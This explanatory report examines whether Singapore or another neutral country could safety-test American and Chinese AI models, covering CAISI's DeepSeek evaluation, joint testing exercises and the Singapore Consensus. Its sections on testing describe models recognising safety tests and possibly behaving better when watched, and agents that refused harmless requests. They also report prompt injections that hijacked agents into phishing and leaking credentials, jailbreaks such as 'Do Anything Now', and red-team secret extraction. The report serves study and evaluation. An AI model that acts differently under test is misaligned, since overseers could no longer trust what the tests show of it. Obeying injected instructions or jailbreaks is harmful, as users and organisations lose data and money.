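# Singapore, Switzerland and other neutral countries as hosts for testing American and Chinese AI models

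## Why would a third country test American and Chinese models?

Neutral-host testing is a proposal for a third country or an international body to test the safety of American and Chinese AI models, with both governments accepting the results. The United States and China make the world's most powerful models. Each has reasons to worry about what the other's models can do, but little reason to believe the other's test reports. Singapore and Switzerland are the obvious candidates for host because both keep working relations with the two governments.

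### Evaluations, weights and access

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluations discussed here test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for weak safeguards, which let users easily get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Testers often compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

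What a tester can find out depends on its access to the model. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access, usually giving outsiders only query access, in which the tester sends inputs over a network and reads the outputs. Query access reveals little of the model, but the developer may be able to read the test questions as they arrive, and the tester has to trust that the model answering is the one on sale. A tester who holds the weights avoids both problems, but the developer then has to accept that someone else has a complete copy of its most valuable asset.

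Many of China's best models are open-weight, so an American laboratory can download one and test it in private without asking anyone. The best American models are closed, so Chinese laboratories mostly cannot test them this way.

Since 2023 governments have been setting up AI safety institutes, which test AI models and study how to test them. Britain founded the first. The American institute has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2025 and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of these institutes cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose founding members did not include China.

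China has a counterpart in name, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association mainly represented China in talks abroad when the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, studied it, and it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Shanghai AI Lab, however, has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said the results were similar to Anthropic's, according to a later Carnegie Endowment essay (2026). That is one executive's remark, but it is encouraging that the two laboratories seem to have reached similar results separately.

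Chinese models receive less outside scrutiny than American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have standing relationships with independent evaluators and government institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey of third-party assessment, found no known case of outsiders testing a Chinese system before its release.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

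The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI found starker differences in security. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack one by putting malicious instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. R1-0528 then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference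 models.

Other findings had less to do with safety. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. CAISI counted four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in the DeepSeek models' responses as in the American models'. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The framing followed from CAISI's assignment. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and its tasks include assessing international AI competition.

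There is no known public Chinese reply to the specific findings. Critics could object that CAISI chose the benchmarks, kept some of them private so that nobody else could rerun them, and mixed prices and politics in with security. These objections do little to weaken the strongest results. The choice of jailbreak might explain part of the gap between 94% and 8%, but hardly all of it, and any competent laboratory could try the same test on R1-0528 because DeepSeek had published its weights. The evaluation still lacked a tester that Beijing had no reason to dismiss.

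### Official talks up to December 2026

Washington and Beijing hold high-level talks on AI, but these have covered little so far. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the idea of an official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 without formalising it. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry described the same talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), so the subject is being handled by officials who work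 mainly on tariffs.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week turned the proposal into an agreement. The visit brought no major breakthrough, but both governments confirmed a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their official texts are almost identical except in what they call AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to adopt it. The Chinese State Council's version, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is small, but it suggests that the two governments may also struggle to publish the same verdict on a model.

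*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear after the summit which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff it. Direct lines between the two have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful, telling Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not prior strategic trust. The United States and China would need much more than that acknowledgement to test each other's models.

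The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's public summary of the US-China dialogue did not mention such an exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

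The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not produce one either. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The concrete result, as Bessent described it the next day, was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

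Both governments have also set limits on what they will accept. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that while in Shenzhen Trump again opposed global regulation of AI. Washington would therefore reject a host that looked like the beginnings of a world regulator, however good its laboratories were.

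In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) argued in October that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that cast the AI race as one between democratic and authoritarian regimes. The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. That same month, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. China called the charge groundless. Beijing's position implies that a host country would have to let Chinese experts help choose the tests, since running Chinese models on tests written elsewhere would probably not be enough.

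Neither the American nor the Chinese government has disclosed any government-backed joint test of the two countries' models. CAISI compared models from both countries, but the American government alone designed and ran the comparison and announced the result. The Network has run several joint exercises among its members' institutes, but China was not a partner. The exchange Bessent expected would concern methods, which the two governments could share without giving each other access to any models.

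### Venue, operator and judge

"Hosting" a test can mean three different jobs, and they ask for very different amounts of trust.

A host that serves only as a venue provides the site and the computers. The Americans and the Chinese agree on the tests and bring their own people to run them. They only need to trust the host to prevent anyone, including its own intelligence service, from stealing the model weights or copying the test questions, and not to stop the tests partway through. They don't need a high opinion of the host's scientists. This arrangement is difficult because the two rivals still have to agree on every test.

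An operator runs the tests itself, so both sides must also trust its competence and even-handedness. A tester makes many small choices that can change a score, such as how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies three main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models: making sure the right model is being tested, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the tests effective. The operator would have to deal with all three. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), joint testing may also give partners privileged access to the evaluation systems as well as the models, and either could leak. The paper treats work on evaluation methods as the safer place to begin.

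The Network's exercises show that one country can help design a test that another runs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. Kenya contributed substantively to the design of an exercise on AI agents, bringing in regional risks, but has no documented record of running a model in any of the exercises. Canada, a much richer country, has no such record either. An arrangement in which American and Chinese experts design the tests and a third country runs them would not be very different.

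A judge goes further and publishes a verdict, such as that a model is too dangerous to release or that one country's safeguards are worse than the other's. Both sides must then trust the host to decide how much risk is too much and to stand by its verdict under pressure. A small state that finds against an American or Chinese model has to expect a reaction from a government that can hurt its trade. The DeepSeek evaluation shows the risk of adding a verdict, since the same scores would have been far harder to dismiss if they had been published as a plain list of weaknesses for DeepSeek to fix.

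### Who has asked for a neutral host

Fewer people than one might expect have proposed that a third country test American and Chinese models. Singapore came close to offering itself as a host in October 2024, when Chan Chun Sing, then its education minister, said the country wanted to be "a trusted and neutral place" where people could bring the best technology together. Chia (2024), in *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration*, reported that Chan had challenged a local university to have the best American and Chinese models "working side by side". Chan was describing a venue for building and using AI, not for safety testing.

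The remarks do explain why a third country might want to test these models. Chan judged a model by whether it benefits Singapore, wherever it comes from, and the university already worked with both Meta and Alibaba. A country that runs its services on models from both powers needs to know how those models fail, and it cannot count on either power to look for the failures that matter locally. In the Network's exercise on agents, automated judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which neither the American nor the Chinese government has much reason to prioritize.

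The nearest thing to a direct call for such testing came on 21 September 2026, a day after the New York talks. *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* (Richardson and Plueckebaum, 2026) proposed Singapore as a convenor and testbed for "verifiable AI governance", which means rules whose observance other parties can check. Singapore would then be a venue and perhaps an operator, but not a judge. Three days later Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore's digital ministry, said countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting despite their different approaches to regulation, according to *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026). American and Chinese scientists had already helped to write the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities for AI safety.

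Other advocates of US–China testing do not propose a third-country host. The Carnegie essay of May 2026 urged the two governments to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Both ideas would cost less than a neutral laboratory and could start sooner, and they may well be the right first step. But if the governments only exchange methods, each will still test its own country's models and doubt the other's results.

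## What has Singapore tested so far, and with whom?

Singapore has helped lead all three of the Network's joint testing exercises and ran many of the tests itself. Its partners were mostly American allies, and they wanted to improve their testing methods, not to find out whose models were safer. None of the exercises produced a published score for a named Chinese model.

### Who tests AI in Singapore

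The Singapore AI Safety Institute is made up of two organisations. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital economy, sets policy and deals with foreign governments. The Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University, leads the technical work in partnership with IMDA.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page gives two priorities for testing: how models behave in different languages and cultures, and how agents behave. It lists work with Japan on translating safety benchmarks, with Canada on whether automated grading is consistent across languages, and with South Korea on agents, but it names no Chinese institute. The research topics on the Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page include watermarks for AI-generated content and the use of language models to attack other language models.

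Much of IMDA's other work concerns applications, which are products built around a model, such as a customer-service chatbot with its own instructions, filters and access to company records. Testing an application shows whether the product works properly and keeps its data safe, while testing a frontier model shows what the model could do in any product, or in the hands of a criminal. The American and Chinese governments worry mainly about the models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that when three of the Network's members each wrote about an open problem in evaluation that year, Singapore wrote about how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models.

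IMDA has published a testing toolkit called AI Verify and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also has a Global AI Assurance Sandbox for trying out ways to check AI products. The AI Verify Foundation brings companies, policymakers and standards bodies into this work. In April 2026, for example, it held a meeting on how to apply testing standards through the sandbox.

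The institute tests models with Moonshot, an open-source tool that runs sets of prompts through a model and collects the results. Singapore put the questions from the Network's second exercise on Moonshot, where anyone can download them. A sceptical government could rerun those tests, which it cannot do with CAISI's private benchmarks, but a developer can also train its model on the questions.

### The pilot of 2024

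The Network's first exercise was small, and the only one of the three in which the United States took part. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They wanted to see whether three teams would get the same results, so they chose public benchmarks that had little to do with danger, including school mathematics problems and reading comprehension.

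On the mathematics problems, the American team first measured 96.4% correct answers, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%, although the American and Singaporean teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and records and went through the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to how much text the model could write before the software cut it off. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives Singapore's corrected score as 96.2%.

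Debugging could not remove the gap between the three teams' scores on the reading test. The American team measured 82.7 out of 100 after spending extra time improving its instructions to the model and having it reason step by step. Singapore measured 77.5 and Britain 73.3, both using basic instructions. All three scores were legitimate, so a tester who puts more effort into one country's model than into the other's could create a gap of nearly 10 points without cheating.

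The three governments were friendly, met every week, and had no stake in how Llama scored. If American and Chinese teams had found the same gap between their results, each might well have suspected the other of bias, and neither would have been eager to share its code. The institutes suggested registering an experiment's design in advance, which a contested comparison would need from the start.

### Ten languages

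The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part with Singapore, but the United States and China did not.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering five categories of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A third model graded the answers, and then people from the institutes graded them too. Where the two disagreed, the human grade counted.

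On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. The automated judge's ratings differed from the human graders' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the automated judge had passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

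Canada's work on Cantonese shows how much judgements about acceptable answers can depend on the country. The Canadian institute translated its prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts made no sense as tests. One was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Americans and Chinese would find it far harder to agree on acceptable answers about politics or state security than about copyright. A host would do better to leave such subjects out and test only for dangers that both governments recognise.

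Vij and colleagues named the two models but did not disclose which model earned which score. This may have helped keep the exercise friendly, and it did not harm the study, which was about methods. The same omission would defeat the purpose of a comparison meant to show two governments how dangerous each other's models are.

### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The Network published the results of its third exercise in July 2025. The same nine participants, again without the United States or China, this time tested agents. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and the European Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Cybersecurity is much closer than fraud or leaks to what Washington and Beijing fear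 from each other's models.

In Singapore's part, two anonymous models worked as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Each got 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file storage. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, used three kinds of task:

- The user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused outright.
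- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. The agent passed if the hidden instruction had no effect.
- The request was innocent but vague or risky, such as publishing a list of posts when one of them contained a password. The agent passed if it finished the job safely or asked the user what to do.

The larger model passed 46% of its tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from about 14% to 35%. The failures include incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in ways like these.

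Grading was also less reliable than in the second exercise. Two other models served as automated judges, one large and closed, the other smaller and open-weight. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the smaller on 23% to 41%. Both judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were generally more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. An automated judge might therefore treat a model differently depending on the language of the test, so an important comparison would need human graders fluent in both English and Chinese. Singapore should find them more easily than most countries. The human graders also could not always agree on whether a task was malicious, for instance whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

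The United States did not take part in these two exercises but remained in the Network, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI wants the Network's practices to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is not a member, and this American aim would give Beijing good reason to refuse a test that Singapore ran in the Network's name. Singapore would have to run the test in its own name or that of another group.

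### The same tasks in Singapore and Seoul

Of Singapore's testing so far, its work with South Korea is the most useful to anyone planning a contested test. The two countries' institutes gave the same tasks to the same models, but each built its own testing system to see how much the system affected the result.

*Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, January 2026) describes the first round, in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes ran three anonymous models through 11 office and customer-service tasks. The best model handled sensitive data without any error in 57% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. It was both fully safe and fully correct in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of Korea's. The institutes attributed the differences to their set-ups and to the software that turns a model into an agent.

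The two institutes refined the tests and reported on a larger round in June. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks, six developed by each institute. In one, an assistant has to arrange a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. Its notes include the fact that its employer may sue the other company, which only colleagues should see. Each institute ran every task ten times with each of three models, two closed and one open-weight. Both used the same criteria and automated judge.

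On the six tasks that Singapore had developed, the two systems gave these results:

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's system | Fully correct, Korea's system | Fully correct and safe, Singapore's system | Fully correct and safe, Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 38% | 42% | 17% | 15% |
| B (closed) | 58% | 35% | 58% | 35% |
| C (open-weight) | 50% | 43% | 23% | 27% |

Model B looked the most capable of the three models in Singapore's results, but it completed the fewest tasks correctly in Korea's system. With 60 runs per model, however, the Korean scores are close to a tie. The rankings were more consistent when a run had to be both correct and safe. By that measure, Model B came first in both systems, on Singapore's tasks and on Korea's, and the other two models stayed in the same order.

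A host could therefore have two teams build separate systems, perhaps one with American advisers and one with Chinese, and publish only the findings on which both agree. That would roughly double the work, but it would protect the host from the charge that its own software had determined the winner.

### Chinese testers in Singapore

Chinese experts have already come to Singapore to test AI. In January 2026 IMDA held its second red-teaming challenge. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract secrets from simulated applications. A partner institute in each country chose that country's team, and China's partner was Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that is not part of the government. The first challenge, in late 2024, looked for biased stereotypes in four language models.

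Participants had three hours for seven applications, first in English and then in a language of their own region. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates for four kinds of attack, three of which worked more often in the regional languages. Attacks that exploit how a model splits text into small units succeeded in 22% of attempts in English and 53% in the regional languages. One participant tried 58 techniques over more than an hour before an application revealed its secret in English. In Khmer, the same application revealed it at once when asked whether it knew any special words, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

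The applications ran on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Gemma that AI Singapore, a national research programme, had adapted for South-East Asia. The Chinese team was attacking American technology under rules written by Singapore and with Google's support. This sets a modest precedent for a neutral venue, and it met no evident objection. But the stakes were very low, because anyone can download Gemma, nobody compared it with a Chinese model, and a password leaked from a fictional chatbot would not embarrass any government.

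American and Chinese experts also meet in the committee that writes international AI standards. Singapore has proposed a standard there, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red-teaming, to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The committee discussed it in Singapore in April 2026, at a meeting of more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, including the American and Chinese ones, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

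Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives the full designation as ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8. AWI stands for "approved work item", meaning the committee had agreed to work on the text but had not finished it. TS stands for "technical specification", which ranks below a full international standard. It could still be valuable, because if American and Chinese delegates both approve a method for reporting prompts, settings and scoring, a host can adopt that method without seeming to take a side. Such a standard would not settle which dangers to test for or how much risk is too much.

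### Agreements with American developers

Singapore needs developers' help to examine closed models in any depth or before release. In 2026 it signed agreements with several American companies, and two of the agreements cover safety testing.

IMDA and Microsoft signed their agreement on 12 June. They will develop methods for testing models and agents, including in different languages, and share information on safety. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported that the two would "explore" ways to get access to frontier models for testing, which is not a promise of access. TechNode Global described this part as a policy framework for trusted access. Microsoft has its own models and sells access to those of OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service, but IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer as those two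 companies are. Microsoft has similar agreements with the British institute and CAISI.

In April, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations after the model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. IMDA said early access lets trusted partners strengthen their defences before attackers can use such a model.

Anthropic, which counts Singapore's sovereign wealth fund among its major investors, signed an agreement with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information on 14 October. The company agreed to hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, who heads the company's Asia-Pacific policy work, said the same day that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models. Organisations in any country, including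 Singapore, can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity.

Singapore's agreements with OpenAI and Google in May were mainly about using AI rather than testing it. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to a partnership that includes an applied AI lab, according to MDDI's *OpenAI launches applied AI lab in Singapore*. Google's agreement covers the use of its models in fields such as health and education, according to W.Media's *Google and Singapore ink MOU to deploy frontier AI at scale* (2026).

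These agreements give Singapore contacts at the American laboratories but no right to test a closed American model before its release, so it could run a pre-release comparison only if the companies volunteered. Singapore can test many of the best Chinese models without any agreement, but its documented cooperation with China on testing is much more limited, consisting of Concordia AI's part in the challenge and shared membership of a standards committee. If Singapore wants Beijing to accept its results, it will have to involve Chinese developers or a Chinese state laboratory, even where it doesn't need their permission to test.

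### Neo Research and named Chinese models

Neo Research, a small private Singapore company that evaluates AI safety, has gone further than the government. In 2026 it published results for several Chinese models by name and compared them with an American model.

Neo Research was studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would lead the tester to rate it too highly. The company used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported evaluation awareness scores of 60% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%.

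It is not entirely clear what the percentages measure. The Next Web described them as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its answers. The announcement of a talk on the findings, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, said only that Kimi K2.6 had shown awareness in 60% of test instances, which is a weaker claim because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. A low score is not necessarily good news either, since Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's to weaker reasoning. DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the scenario as fictional, but it did not act on this consistently.

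Singapore's official testers had run into the same problem. In the third joint exercise, some agents remarked that they seemed to be in a simulation, and one invented a false identity as asked but advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. Singapore and South Korea later replaced obviously fake details, such as the address bob@example.com, with realistic ones. Baek and colleagues still found that some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation.

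Neo Research also tried a three-year-old jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", which tells a model to ignore its safety training. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max resisted it. The DeepSeek result fits CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, and it comes from a tester outside the American government. The results also show that Chinese developers differ a good deal, which comparing "American" and "Chinese" AI as groups would hide.

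Neo Research's estimate that V4 Pro was three to six months behind Claude Mythos Preview in cyber capability deserves more caution. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so the company may have relied on published results instead of testing the two models side by side. However, the estimate is consistent with DeepSeek's own assessment of V4 Pro.

Neo Research's work shows that people in Singapore can test American and Chinese models with the same method and publish unflattering findings about both countries' models. A private company can do this without permission, and neither government has to respond. The AI Safety Institute is in a more delicate position. In its later tests with the Network and with South Korea, it did not disclose which model earned which score. To compare models by name, it would have to give up that practice, or at least share each model's scores privately with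 the two governments and the developers.

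## What did American and Chinese scientists agree on in the Singapore Consensus?

The Singapore Consensus lists the research problems that a large group of scientists, many of them American or Chinese, consider most urgent for making AI safe. It has had two editions, in 2025 and 2026. The contributors agree that outsiders need secure ways to test models and that rivals could share some safety work. They have not chosen a test for both countries to use, or decided what result would mean a model is too dangerous.

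### How the two editions were written

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss the first edition of the Consensus. A planning committee of eight had written a consultation draft based on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and on research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, NIST and others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes several rounds of written and in-person comments from the participants. The final text includes only points on which the researchers broadly agreed.

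Three committee members worked at American universities and two at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The other three came from Mila, a Canadian research institute, and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a short notice with the same title as the consensus text, called that text a "living document". More than 100 people from 13 countries attended a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the organisers again collected several rounds of comments. The resulting text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out in July.

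All eight committee members stayed on for the second edition, and six more joined. Three of the new members work for Chinese organisations: Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. That made five members from Chinese organisations and four from American ones. Concordia AI also supplied one of the three lead writers and shared the secretariat with IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The Chinese experts' role was close to the equal say that Beijing wants in setting AI standards.

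This way of drafting tends to hide disputes, because points that divide the participants are likely to be left out. The 2026 paper acknowledges that contributors disagreed about how to rank the priorities, but it doesn't specify who disagreed or about which priorities.

### Who took part

The 2026 list of contributors includes people from these American and Chinese organisations, among others:

| | American | Chinese |
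|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Universities | Harvard, UC Berkeley | Fudan, Tsinghua, Zhejiang |
| Government bodies and state-backed laboratories | None | CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab |

Two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. The list of contributors also includes people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from CAISI or any other US government body. The 2025 list had nobody from a US federal body either, though it included one person from New York City's technology office. American officials may have attended without contributing to the text.

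The Chinese companies are an important addition, since the 2025 list had no major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are still missing. DeepSeek's absence matters most, because CAISI criticised its models in 2025.

Everyone contributed as an individual, and both editions state that contributors' views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers. An Alibaba researcher's participation therefore does not mean that Alibaba would hand over a model for testing, and the two CAICT researchers did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

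### What they agreed to study

The 2025 edition has three parts. Risk assessment covers how to measure the likelihood and severity of harm, including by testing models. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it to do that, and check that it does. Control covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it misbehaves.

The 2026 edition adds a fourth part, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the harm that prevention fails to stop. Examples include patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The 2025 edition had a short section on the subject in its part on control. Casper and Mindermann explain that prevention alone had proved insufficient as misuse grew. For instance, new models had abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

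The more important change for anyone planning a shared test is the attention to evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, could not treat its results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of the model's real tendencies because the model remarked so often on being tested. The 2026 contributors want tests that models cannot tell from real use, and they want outside testers to have enough access to detect and neutralise evaluation awareness, which would be difficult for a host that can only query the model.

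The agreement goes somewhat beyond pleasantries, as some of the text must have been uncomfortable for the companies involved. The Singapore Consensus describes open-weight models as 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and says they cannot be safeguarded in the same ways, because users can remove the protections. A researcher from Alibaba, which publishes open-weight models, contributed to it. Staff from the American developers also contributed, although it describes persistent jailbreaks of leading models and failures in the developers' own evaluations.

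The 2026 edition also has a companion report on agents, which sets out ten principles for managing their risks. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. Others are to log what an agent does and to have a reliable way to stop it. The report compares official guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and finds some of the clearest agreement on least privilege. NIST and CAISI's work with industry suggests different levels of trust for different uses of an agent's tools, while China's industry ministry tells organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges.

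The two countries are also working separately on similar tests. CAISI has studied how to evaluate whether attackers can hijack an agent, and CAICT has started a project to red-team open-source applications. Comparing these two methods would be a modest first job for a neutral host. However, the companion report describes its findings as exploratory and reports less agreement on agents than on more established areas of AI risk.

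### Areas of mutual interest

Both editions mark some subjects as "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that competitors could share without losing much. The standard comparison is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because any crash makes people afraid to fly.

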